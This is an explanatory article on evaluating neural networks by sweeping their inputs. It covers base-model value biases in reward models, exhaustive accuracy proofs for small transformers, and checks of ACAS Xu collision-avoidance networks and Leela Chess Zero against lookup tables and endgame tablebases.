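Llama is eight times as likely as Gemma to answer "Freedom" and ten thousand times as likely to answer with the stray symbol. The raw log-ratio therefore ranks the symbol far above "Freedom", although neither model would produce the symbol in millions of attempts. The weighted score is about ten million times as high for "Freedom" as for the symbol.

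The weighting also means the score is no longer the reward from the formula. A token now needs a substantial probability in at least one model to reach either end of the list, so even a large relative difference between the two models' probabilities for a rare word has little effect on its score.

To test the measure, the researchers made a known change to a model and tried to detect it. They trained a copy of Gemma 2 2B to answer questions with one of ten words about authority, including "obedience", "hierarchy" and "duty". The training set paired each word with 36 questions, and training made 50 passes through it. The altered model then answered each of nine unseen questions with one of the ten words. The researchers compared the altered and original models using eight candidate measures, including the raw log-ratio.

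When the test prompts had the same chat formatting as the training prompts, four of the measures, including MWLR, put all ten words in their top ten. With different formatting, MWLR tied for best with a version that weights by the second model's probability alone. Christian and colleagues chose MWLR because swapping the two models reverses its ranking. The test was easy because 50 passes over ten words make a much cruder change than any natural difference between two chatbots.

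MWLR, applied to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B on the "greatest thing ever" question, ranked "Freedom" first among 85,517 shared tokens and "Love" second to last, just above the asterisks that start bold text. Several other high-ranking tokens, such as "Un", "Cur" and "Har", are probably the beginnings of longer words.

The researchers then compared three sizes of Gemma 2 with seven Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairs, and "Love" was always among the bottom two tokens. The gap generally grew with the size of either model. The 21 pairs share only ten models and one question, so they aren't independent confirmations. The gap may also grow only because larger models concentrate their probability on fewer answers, which the weighting rewards.

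The scores don't show that Llama would choose freedom over love, either. "Love" scores −0.644 in the comparison with the largest Gemma, but that score is possible even if Llama 3.2 3B answers "Love" up to 40% of the time, as long as Gemma gives that answer nearly every time.

### Two bases, one set of preferences

To test the base model's effect directly, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the instruction-trained versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They used the same preference pairs, loss function and settings for both base models. One set of runs used about 77,000 pairs from a Skywork collection, and others used between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a separate collection, Unified Feedback.

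They saved a copy of each model, called a checkpoint, every 1,000 training steps and used each checkpoint to score the whole vocabulary on the "greatest thing ever" question. Comparing these sweeps shows when a ranking forms, which a sweep of the finished model can't show.

In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two models was widest at the first checkpoint. It narrowed over the first four checkpoints but did not close, and then stayed roughly constant until training ended at step 9,578. Preference training moved the two models towards each other. The Gemma-based model raised agency words such as "choice" and lowered communion words such as "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based model raised "families" and "marriages" and lowered "accuracy" and "decision".

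The ranking of the rest of the vocabulary had also largely settled by step 4,000. Kendall's tau between the rankings at that step and at the end was about 0.75 for the Llama-based model and 0.85 for the Gemma-based one. Ignoring ties, about 88% and 93% of token pairs, respectively, were already in their final order.

The highest-scoring tokens showed a less clear pattern than the category averages. At the end of training, the Gemma-based model ranked "Wonder" and "sonder" highest. "Sonder" also ranked near the top in Ray2333's Gemma-based model but isn't in the new Llama-based model's top five, so its high score probably comes partly from Gemma. The Llama-based model ended with "groot" (Dutch for "big") first and "LOVE" second, so a model can evidently prefer agency words as a group without ranking "freedom" first.

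More data reduced the gap between Gemma and Llama, while the choice between the two collections made little difference. The researchers estimate that mitigating the gap takes about 100,000 preference pairs or more. That figure is rough because only the 106,000-pair runs used more than that. Every run also passed through its data twice, so more data meant more training steps, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

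Two further comparisons suggest that 100,000 pairs won't always be enough. The researchers repeated the training with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba, and the resulting reward model favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. The gap between it and the others didn't narrow during the Skywork run and may have widened. It also persisted in the largest Unified Feedback run.

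The other exception is the pair of Ray2333 models that prompted the investigation. Their developers trained them on more than 630,000 preference pairs, but a large gap remained. The developers also added a regularizer, an extra term in the training loss that preserves the model's ability to generate text. This may also preserve the base model's preferences, though nobody has tested this by training the same models without the regularizer. The contrast between "LOVE" and "freedom" may therefore be larger in these two models than in ordinary reward models.

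### What the experiment says about pretraining

The two training runs differed only in their starting model, so the remaining gap must come from that difference, apart from chance variation between runs. The paper seems to report one run for each combination of starting model and data, with a fixed random seed, so the size of that variation is unknown. But the gap appeared with both data collections and at several amounts of data, so chance is unlikely to explain its direction.

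The paper's title goes further and attributes the bias to pretraining, but base models also differ in size, architecture, vocabulary and later training by their developers. The best evidence for pretraining is that the agency and communion pattern already exists in the pretrained versions of Gemma and Llama. However, the researchers didn't build reward models from those versions or vary the pretraining text while keeping everything else the same. The pattern could have started in pretraining and then grown or shrunk when Google and Meta trained the models to follow instructions.

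Later training affects reward models in other ways. *RewardBench 2* (2025), the successor to the benchmark behind the ten-model sweep, reports results for 120 newly trained reward models. The best one built on the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.9 on the benchmark, while the best one built on Meta's instruction-trained version scored 72.8 with the same mixture of preference data. These scores measure accuracy, not values, but they show that a reward model also inherits effects of its base model's training after pretraining.

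Bhatia and colleagues studied values more directly, in chatbots rather than reward models. They tracked how pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models answered 550 questions on contested subjects such as immigration and abortion as the models were trained further. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, changed the models' positions quickly. In one case, it raised the share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. Later training on a standard preference dataset usually changed the models' positions much less.

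Bhatia and colleagues traced this to standard preference datasets, in which the chosen and rejected answers tend to express nearly the same values. Training on such pairs does little to change the model's values. When they built a dataset in which the two answers did differ in values, preference training could shift the model's positions. The same explanation would fit the reward models. If few pairs contrast agency with communion, the Bradley-Terry loss hardly constrains how the model ranks them, and the base model's ordering can persist. In that case, a small number of well-chosen pairs might remove a bias that 77,000 ordinary pairs did not, though Christian and colleagues didn't try this.

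The controlled runs have other limits. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B are small, and the evidence for larger models comes from the implicit rewards and from the ten public reward models, whose training varied. The researchers also used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Training every weight might erase more of the base model's influence. Finally, the researchers tested only two categories, agency and communion, which they chose after seeing the contrast between "freedom" and "love". Other values might converge faster or not at all.

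### Evidence from other models and longer answers

No other group seems to have repeated the training experiment, but Murthy, Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in chatbots (*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, 2025). They trained a Qwen and a Llama model on two preference datasets with two algorithms. At each checkpoint, they asked the models what a person would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake. They used the answers to estimate how much weight each model gave to being informative, being kind and appearing to be either.

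The largest changes came in the first quarter of training, much as in the reward models. The dataset shifted the weights, but those of the Qwen and Llama models did not converge with each other, and Qwen still put more weight on being informative. Murthy and colleagues conclude that the base model may matter more than the dataset or the algorithm. They started from instruction-trained models, so their results don't isolate pretraining either.

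The effect appears weaker for full-length answers. *RewardBench 2* compared how reward models from different bases ranked eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Reward models tended to rank answers from their own base model, or a close relative, slightly higher than other reward models did. This tendency remained after the researchers separated the reward models by training data.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, looked for a related effect in five reward models and found little sign that the base model mattered more than other language models. For 4,800 answers to realistic prompts, they measured how probable each answer was under one language model compared with a panel of others. They then calculated the Spearman rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, between this relative probability and the reward. The table shows the results for the four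 reward models whose own base was among the language models tested.

| Reward model | Correlation with its own base | Correlation with Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| AllenAI, Llama-based, 8B | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Skywork, Llama-based, 8B | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Skywork, Qwen3-based, 8B | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Skywork, Qwen3-based, 0.6B | −0.05 | 0.37 |

All four reward models had a higher correlation with Qwen2.5-7B, which wasn't the base of any of them, than with their own base. This suggests that reward models don't simply inherit their base model's preferences. The two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models share a training procedure but have different bases. Their correlations with Llama's probabilities were 0.19 for the Llama-based model and 0.17 for the Qwen-based one, so changing the base made almost no difference.

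Fein and colleagues measured sensitivity to a model's general style, though, and a reward model could be insensitive to its base model's style and still inherit its ordering of agency and communion. They also pooled scores from different prompts, which probably weakened the correlations because those scores aren't strictly comparable. Their results are evidence that the base model doesn't determine most of a reward model's ranking of ordinary answers, but they don't contradict the narrower finding about values.

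## A small transformer tested on all 16.8 million inputs

Gross and colleagues trained small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers. They could run a model on every possible input and check every answer. In contrast, a sweep of a reward model covers only part of its input space, and nobody has a list of correct scores to check the results against. Gross and colleagues also worked out how the transformers do the task, so they could measure how much of the sweep an understanding of the mechanism can replace.

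### The task and the model

Each input is a sequence of numbers from 0 to 63, such as 12, 50, 31, 20. The model scores 64 possible answers and outputs the one with the highest score.

A transformer is a neural network built around attention, a mechanism that combines information from different positions in the input. Language models stack many layers of attention and other components, but these models have one layer with a single attention unit and nothing else, about 8,300 parameters in total. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of them, each from a different random starting point and on 384,000 random sequences, about 2.3% of all possible ones.

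Running one model on all 16,777,216 sequences takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) arithmetic operations. A fifth number would raise this to 2⁵⁴.

### Why a sweep counts as a proof

A model's accuracy is the share of all 16.8 million sequences that it answers correctly. The models averaged 99.92%, which leaves about 13,000 wrong answers per model.

Gross and colleagues prove as a theorem that the model's accuracy over all possible sequences, counted equally, is at least some number b. Each proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a certain computation never returns a number above the true accuracy, whatever the model's weights. The second is the record of running that computation on a particular model, which produces b.

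If the computation tries every sequence and counts the right answers, the result is the accuracy by definition, so the argument takes one line. The record of the computation, however, is enormous. A random sample would give nearly the same figure with far less work, but it wouldn't prove anything about the untested sequences. The interesting proofs lie between exhaustive enumeration and a proof that the accuracy is at least 0%, which takes no computation and is useless.

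Even with the sweep, the theorem covers only exact arithmetic. Computers round their results, and the researchers left the rounding errors to future work.

### Splitting the model into paths

The model's output is a sum of contributions that a researcher can study separately. For a sequence t₁, t₂, t₃, t₄, and leaving out some small effects of position, the score of an answer w is

score(w) = α₁C(t₁, w) + α₂C(t₂, w) + α₃C(t₃, w) + α₄C(t₄, w) + D(t₄, w)

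The α's are attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1. C describes the copying circuit, giving how much the score of the answer w rises when the model attends to a number t. D is the direct path, by which the last number affects the answer without going through attention. Another circuit sets the attention weights by giving each number t an attention score a(t), and each weight is proportional to e^a(t).

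Gross and colleagues examined these components and found a simple algorithm. The attention score rises by about 1.24 from one number to the next, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. The copying circuit then raises the score of whichever number receives attention, usually the largest. The direct path has little effect, and removing the influence of position on attention barely changed accuracy.

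Their "cubic" proof, whose cost grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, needs little more than the division into paths. Take the sequence 12, 50, 31, 20 and some wrong answer w. The model prefers w to 50 if w has the higher score. Multiplying the difference between the two scores by a positive number doesn't change its sign, and the right choice of multiplier turns it into a sum with one term for each number in the sequence:

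h(12) + h(50) + h(31) + h(20), where h(t) = e^a(t) · [C(t, w) − C(t, 50) + D(20, w) − D(20, 50)]

The answer w beats 50 only if this sum is positive. If h(31) is larger than h(12), replacing 12 with 31 makes the sum larger, and if h(12) is larger, replacing 31 with 12 does. So if the model answers correctly on both [31, 50, 31, 20] and [12, 50, 12, 20], it must also be correct on the original sequence. Gross and colleagues prove a more general version that allows for position.

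The proof therefore has to check only "pure" sequences, which contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are 178,816 of these, ignoring the order of the first three numbers. The proof accounts for order by assuming the worst effect that position could have. It also stores the attention scores and the effects of copying in tables, so each case can look them up instead of recalculating them.

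With these reductions, the proof takes about 2²⁵ (34 million) operations, roughly four million times fewer than the sweep. It guarantees an average accuracy of 95.31%. The model gets another 4.6% of sequences right, but the proof can't confirm them because a related pure sequence fails or the worst-case treatment of position is too pessimistic.

The cubic proof's advantage over a sweep grows with the length of the input. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, a sweep would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which Gross and colleagues put at 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The cubic proof took under two minutes and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 88.4%.

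### Why shorter proofs give weaker guarantees

A proof that takes less computation than the cubic one can't check every combination of largest, last and other number, so it has to use more of the algorithm. For example, numbers far below the largest receive very little attention, so the proof can group them and treat each one as having the most harmful effect in the group. Gross and colleagues tried 100 such proofs. The table shows averages over the 151 models, with operation counts rounded to the nearest power of two.

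| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with attention and the direct path approximated | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| The same, with cheaper limits on the attention error | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

Proofs based on more understanding of the model guarantee less because the algorithm describes the model only approximately, and a proof has to allow for everything the description leaves out.

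The attention scores show how serious a problem this is. Nearly all of their variation comes from one pattern, the rise from small numbers to large ones, and the rest looks like noise. In one model, after the researchers removed the main patterns, the remaining error changed the difference between any two attention scores by at most 1.85. On the same scale, a step from one number to the next is about 7 (the model later divides this by √32, which gives the 1.24 above). The error is therefore at most about a quarter of a step, too small to matter much.

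But finding 1.85 requires multiplying four matrices, which the shorter proof is supposed to avoid. A proof that measures each matrix separately has to assume that their errors combine in the worst possible way. One standard method then limits the error to 43, or about six steps. Another that takes less computation gives 2,732, equivalent to several times the whole range from 0 to 63. The errors mostly don't build up, but Gross and colleagues had no short explanation of why, so their proofs couldn't rely on it. They designed a better method that limits the error to 5.67 without multiplying out all four matrices.

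Proofs also lose accuracy when they treat related quantities separately. Suppose one quantity rises from 0 to 63 as the largest number increases, while another falls from 0 to −63 at the same rate. Their sum is always 0, but adding their separate minimums gives −63. The researchers reduced this loss by moving the average of one quantity into the other before taking the minimums. Without this step, the sub-cubic guarantee falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

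Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee improves with the quality of the explanation. Models whose attention scores fitted the single pattern more closely tended to get higher guarantees for the same amount of computation. The size of the guarantee can therefore help to grade an explanation, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using it this way for mechanistic explanations in general.

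### What the sweep leaves unexplained

The sweep gives the exact number of errors and can list them, but it doesn't explain how the model works. Gross and colleagues measure how much a proof leaves unexplained by counting the values it has to take from observation. The sweep treats the model as a table of 2³⁰ unrelated numbers, 64 scores for each of 2²⁴ sequences. The cubic proof leaves only about 2¹⁴ values unexplained.

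The copying circuit has a weakness that can be seen only by examining the model's internals. For the smallest numbers, roughly 0 to 6, attention to a number doesn't reliably raise that number's own score the most. If the model attends to 3, for instance, it may favour another answer. This matters mainly when all four numbers are that small. Gross and colleagues put these cases at about 0.012% of all sequences, although seven small numbers would give 7⁴ = 2,401 sequences, or 0.014%. The weakness probably persists because only about 55 of the 384,000 training sequences would be of this kind, so training hardly penalizes it.

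A researcher with only the list of errors might notice a cluster of small numbers, but couldn't tell whether attention or copying caused them. A researcher who knew only the circuit would still need the sweep to find out which of the 2,401 sequences the model gets wrong, because another path may compensate for weak copying. Even if it failed on all of them, they would make up less than a fifth of an average model's errors, so most errors must have another cause.

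The weakness has little effect on the accuracy figure only because that figure weights all sequences equally. Someone who used the model only on numbers below 7 would encounter it every time. If the researcher has kept the result for each sequence, they can calculate the exact accuracy for that use, or any other, without running the model again.

### Later proofs about neural networks

Other researchers soon applied the method to different tasks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used it to compare explanations of networks that learn group operations, such as addition on a clock face. The paper's new explanation gave tighter guarantees with shorter proofs than earlier explanations did.

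The models that find the largest number lack a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a standard part of language models that makes their behaviour much harder to summarize. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a transformer with an MLP that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had described the MLP by running it on all 3,481 possible inputs. Yip and colleagues call this a "null interpretation", because it shows what the MLP computes but not how. They found that its neurons approximate an integral, where each neuron supplies the area of one rectangle under a curve. This let them use the weights to calculate an upper limit on the MLP's error without running every input.

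In all this work, researchers had to write a new proof by hand for each kind of model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to derive proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a second network that represents the first one's internal activity as a set of features. For a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, this method gives meaningful limits for individual MLP layers. For the whole model, the error terms are still too large for the guarantee to be meaningful, the same problem Gross and colleagues ran into in 2024.

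Researchers often explain a language model through a more readable substitute for one of its parts. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) prove a limit on how far the substitute can differ from the original. They obtain this guarantee by considering only one sentence at a time, together with every version of it that replaces words with synonyms. There are too many versions to list, so they enclose them all in a continuous region and check each layer over that region.

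The results for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, were modest. Even after training designed to help, only two or three of a substitute's 20 most active features provably stayed in the top 20 under such changes. This may be partly due to GPT-2 itself, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its predicted next token 21% of the time.

### Estimates in place of guarantees

Gross and colleagues also suggested getting around the error terms by assuming that these behave typically instead of as badly as possible. This gives a better estimate but no guarantee. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded their project, has pursued this approach.

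In January 2026, ARC released *AlgZoo*, a set of test-case models with 8 to 1,408 parameters. *AlgZoo* counts a model as explained if a researcher can estimate its accuracy by reasoning from its weights. As a practical test, the estimate should be at least as accurate as one from random sampling with the same amount of computation.

ARC's most-studied models find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. Their inputs are real numbers, so nobody can list them all. But each model divides its input space into regions and applies a linear formula in each one, so a researcher can check every region instead. For a model with 10 parameters, checking six regions gives a predicted error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

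The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps in the computation. For a 32-parameter model, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. A 432-parameter model that reads ten numbers was too complex for this approach. The researchers identified neurons that track the largest number so far, and used the idea to build a model by hand that is 99% accurate, compared with 95.3% for the trained one. But they couldn't match most of the trained model's neurons to their design, or estimate that model's accuracy well.

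Size alone is evidently a poor guide to how hard a model is to understand. The transformers that find the largest of four numbers have almost twenty times as many parameters as this 432-parameter model, yet they are much easier to explain. They apply attention once, while the smaller model feeds its internal state back into itself for every input number.

Readers of the post have made some progress. The comment *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model :)* reports that the activity of four neurons closely follows a formula based on the two largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared. Another reader described how the model encodes positions and was asked to use that description to estimate the model's accuracy, which ARC had tried and failed to do.

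ARC has had more success with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates a network's average output by tracking how the distribution of its internal values changes from layer to layer. For networks with random weights and four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, this was 10 to 100 times as efficient as sampling. The method assumes random weights, so it doesn't account for the structure that training gives them.

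Trained models remain the harder case. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, an August 2026 talk on the *AlgZoo* models, Hilton (2026) still called the goal of matching sampling "surprisingly difficult to achieve".

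## Collision-avoidance networks and chess endgames, checked state by state

Researchers have already calculated the best action in every state for aircraft collision avoidance and for chess positions with few pieces. A sweep can therefore be used to count a network's errors as well as show its preferences, as with the transformers that find the largest of four numbers. Those transformers were toy models, but engineers designed the collision-avoidance networks for real aircraft, and the chess program plays at superhuman strength.

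### A table of scores compressed into 45 networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. When another aircraft (the intruder) comes near, the system gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. Its designers calculated a score for each advisory in each state. A state consists of the distance to the intruder, the angle to it, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are no longer safely separated in height, and the previous advisory.

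The resulting table was too large for certified aircraft computers. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) explain in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that it covered 120 million states and took up over 2 gigabytes, even after its designers had shrunk it by a factor of 180. Julian and his colleagues trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table's scores in about 2.4 megabytes. Each network handles one combination of previous advisory and time. It takes the other five quantities as input and returns five scores, so each pairing of a state with an advisory gets one number. The aircraft follows the advisory with the highest score.

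These networks became a standard test for verifiers, programs that analyse a network's internal calculations to prove a statement about every input in a continuous region. One such statement is that the system will command a turn if an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still uses ten of these statements, which make 186 problems across the 45 networks. It allows 116 seconds per problem; the first attempts took from seconds to days. The general verification problem is NP-complete, so the known methods can take exponentially longer as networks grow.

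### Making the inputs finite

Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, made the continuous sensor readings countable by placing a rounding step in front of the network. If f is the network and q the rounding function, the aircraft uses

f_q(x) = f(q(x))

The function q rounds the distance to the nearest of 32 values, each of the two angles to the nearest of 41, and each of the two speeds to the nearest of 4, so the network can receive only 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 different inputs. To check a property, a program runs the network on every rounded state that the property covers and examines the scores.

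The rounding step has to stay in place during flight because it maps every sensor reading to one of the states in the sweep. Without it, the results would not cover readings between the grid points.

The owners of the original training data withheld it for regulatory reasons, so Jia and Rinard adapted an open-source imitation of ACAS Xu. They trained two networks of different sizes for one combination of time and previous advisory. They then timed the sweep against ReluVal, a verifier, on a property that usually takes verifiers a long time to check. The property requires the system to switch from "weak right" to "strong left" when an intruder is close by in a certain direction.

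| Method | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| ReluVal, one property | 0.622 s | 171.239 s |
| Running the 60 states for that property | 0.002 s | 0.002 s |
| Running all 860,672 states | 0.384 s | 0.866 s |

Jia and Rinard report a speed-up of tens of thousands of times, which is true of the larger network, but on the smaller one it is about 300 times. The growth in running time is more informative, since ReluVal took 275 times as long on the larger network as on the smaller one, while the full sweep took just over twice as long. One full sweep is also enough to check any number of properties, whatever the network's design. At these speeds, sweeping a complete set of 35 networks for the open-source system would take 13 to 30 seconds.

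The two methods prove different things, though. ReluVal's result covers the network without rounding, which is harder to check. The sweep is fast because Jia and Rinard changed the system to make it easier to check.

The check must also include every state that a covered reading can round to, even if that state lies outside the property's range. This property covers angles down to −0.4 radians, and readings close to that limit round to −0.471. The 60 states don't seem to include any at that angle, although the full sweep does.

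### Errors in the arithmetic

Many verifiers model a computer's arithmetic inaccurately, so their guarantees can fail. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that contradict a verifier's claims about a network. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that change their behaviour when they detect a particular order or precision of a machine's operations. Every verifier they tested was wrong about these networks. Ordinary networks aren't built to do this, so rounding errors should matter mainly when two advisories have nearly equal scores.

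A sweep avoids the problem if it runs the same software on the same hardware as the aircraft and processes the same number of inputs at once. It then records the numbers that the aircraft will use, errors included, so it needs no theory of how those errors build up. Jia and Rinard ran their states in large batches on a workstation. Their times show that the method is fast, but a sweep for certification would have to run the network as the aircraft does.

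### What rounding costs

Rounding an input to the nearest grid point can change the advisory unless the input is already on the grid. The grid's angles are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can move a reading by up to 4.5 degrees. For an intruder 10,000 feet away, that shifts its position sideways by nearly 800 feet, more than the 500 feet of horizontal separation that defines a near mid-air collision.

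Jia and Rinard didn't measure how often rounding changes the advisory. They argue that the loss is acceptable because the original table already uses the nearest entry for each reading and gives effective advice in simulation.

Julian and colleagues provide some indirect evidence of how rounding would affect collision rates. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.55 in 10,000 with the table and 1.27 in 10,000 with a single large network without rounding. They attribute the improvement to the network's smoother behaviour between grid points, which rounding would remove. If rounding brought that network back to the table's performance, its collision rate would rise by about a fifth. But the final version of the 45 small networks had almost the same rate as an updated table, 1.45 against 1.47 in 10,000, so bringing them back to the table's performance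 would make little difference.

A finer grid would leave smaller gaps between the states checked. Halving all five steps would multiply the number of states by about 32, and the smaller network could still score them all in around 12 seconds. But the original table has no entries for the new states, so the sweep could check safety properties there but not compare the scores with known answers.

### Counting errors against the table

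Jia and Rinard's smaller network chose the same advisory as the table in 96.87% of grid states and the larger one in 98.54%, which leaves about 27,000 and 12,600 disagreements. The networks had trained on this table, so the disagreements are errors in compressing it rather than failures to generalize to new data.

An overall percentage can hide where the errors are. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) tested five of the original 45 networks. The networks agreed with the table in 92% to 99% of the states where it gives "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of the states where it commands a turn. If 95% of a network's states were clear of conflict, the first network they tested would score about 96% overall, even though it gives the wrong advisory in over 40% of the states where the aircraft should turn.

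Julian and colleagues had reported 90% to 94% agreement on turns, but for their single large network. Boniol and colleagues also used different tables, five with nearly 90 million states each, which together hold far more than the 120 million states in the table that Julian and colleagues describe. Some of the disagreements may therefore come from comparing the networks with a version of the table they were not trained on.

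Once a sweep has listed every error, engineers can correct the errors without retraining the network. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes storing the states that a network gets wrong in a small table. The aircraft checks this table first and runs the network only if it finds no entry. In the best designs for simplified open-source systems, the network alone was right in at least 97% of states, and the network and small table together were right in all of them. Their combined size was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for horizontal advisories and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones.

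This guarantee again covers only the grid points. An earlier version of the idea used verifiers to check 304,000 continuous boxes of states, so its guarantee also covered the states between grid points, but only for one pair of speeds and one time value. With Jia and Rinard's rounding step, checking the grid points would be enough to cover the states between them too.

### Correct decisions and safe flights

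Agreement with the table doesn't prove that the aircraft will avoid a collision. Every advisory changes the aircraft's course, which changes the next state, and a dangerous sequence can consist of decisions that each look reasonable.

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) extended the rounding method to whole flights. They divided all possible collisions into about 1.27 million groups and worked backwards one second at a time. At each step they ran the networks on every rounded state that could have come before, and kept those where the networks would give the advisory leading to the collision. If this chain reached a state beyond the system's operating range, they had found a flight that begins safely and ends in a collision.

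The search usually found a collision in under a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed the flights with the original networks and no rounding, the aircraft still collided. In one case, the aircraft was already moving clear of a faster intruder approaching from behind when the system turned it back into the intruder's path. The collisions occurred even though the tests assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to advisories and an intruder that flies straight.

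Bak and Tran did prove the rounded system safe when the aircraft using it flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, which took 32 minutes. The proof doesn't cover the system without rounding. They also ran the networks rather than the table, so the collisions could come from the compression or from the table's original scores. The table is the designers' best solution to a simplified model of flight, so a network can match it perfectly and still be unsafe.

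### Leela Chess Zero on 20.7 million positions

The right answers are more certain in chess endgames. A tablebase lists the result of every position with a given set of pieces, assuming perfect play by both sides. A program builds it by working backwards from the checkmates to the positions from which a player can reach one, and so on. Complete tablebases exist for up to seven pieces, including the kings.

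Haque, Wei and Müller (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used endgame tablebases to test Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. Its network gives each legal move a probability and estimates how good the position is, and a search uses both to explore the moves that might follow. The researchers ran the program on every position with three or four pieces, counting symmetrical positions once and leaving out lost positions and those where every move gives the same result. They defined a mistake as a move that turns a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

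| Ending (each side also has a king) | Positions | Mistakes by the network alone | Mistakes with a 400-step search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn, queen or rook against nothing | 54,031 | 5 | 0 |
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 |
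| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 |

The network alone made a mistake in 0.23% of positions. With the search, it made 714 mistakes, or about one in every 29,000 positions. An early version of the network, with little training, was wrong in 10% of positions without the search and 0.8% with it.

Error rates varied with the type of position. In queen against rook, only 3.4% of the positions are draws, and the network alone misjudged about 2% of the draws, compared with 0.15% of the wins. Haque and colleagues also grouped the positions by the number of moves to checkmate. The network's error rate was higher in groups with fewer positions, perhaps because such positions were rare in its training games. They hadn't counted the positions in those games, so this remains a guess. With the search, mistakes occurred only where checkmate was far away.

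Searching occasionally made the move worse. In one position with a pawn on each side, the network's first choice was a pawn move that wins. With up to 1,600 search steps, however, the program chose a king move that only draws, because the network slightly overestimated the resulting position. The program returned to the winning move after about 2,700 steps. Without the tablebase, a researcher would see only that the program had switched moves, and might well trust the longer search.

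Haque's master's thesis, also called *On the Road to Perfection?*, extends the study to five pieces. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) applies a similar standard to Connect Four and Chomp. The paper distinguishes superhuman play, which beats strong opponents, from perfect play, which requires the best move in every legal position.

Haque and colleagues don't count a move as a mistake if it delays a win without giving it up. In theory, a program could move its rook back and forth without making a mistake until the game ended in a draw under the rule that limits play to fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. To find out whether a program can win, researchers have to follow its moves to the end of the game.

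### Forcing checkmate against one defence or all of them

Garrido Merchán (2026), in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, applied this stricter test to untrained networks, for which language models wrote every weight from the rules of the game. Two of the tasks were to checkmate a lone king with a king and rook, and with a king and queen. There are 175,168 legal positions with the rook's side to move and 144,508 with the queen's side to move. The queen endgame has fewer because a queen attacks more squares than a rook, and a position is illegal if the lone king is in check when it is the other side's turn.

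The table shows how often networks written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 delivered checkmate.

| Test | King and rook | King and queen |
|---|---|---|
| Against every possible defence | 8.66% | 29.16% |
| Against one particular defender | 61.79% | 54.41% |

In the first test, a position counts as a success only if the network wins whatever the lone king does. The king usually has several replies. If it had three at each turn, a ten-move win would involve tens of thousands of games, and the position would count as a failure if the king escaped in any of them. Against a particular defender, the network has to win only one game from each position.

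A program can run the first test without playing out all those games. It marks the positions where the network gives checkmate at once, then those where the network's move leaves the king only replies that lead to marked positions. It repeats the second step until it finds no more positions to mark.

The paper calls the defender "search-based" in one place and "optimal" in another. Even an optimal defender could miss many of the escapes, because the defence that lasts longest against perfect play isn't necessarily the one that exposes a particular network's weaknesses. The choice of test also changes which network looks better, since the rook network does better against the single defender but far worse against all defences.

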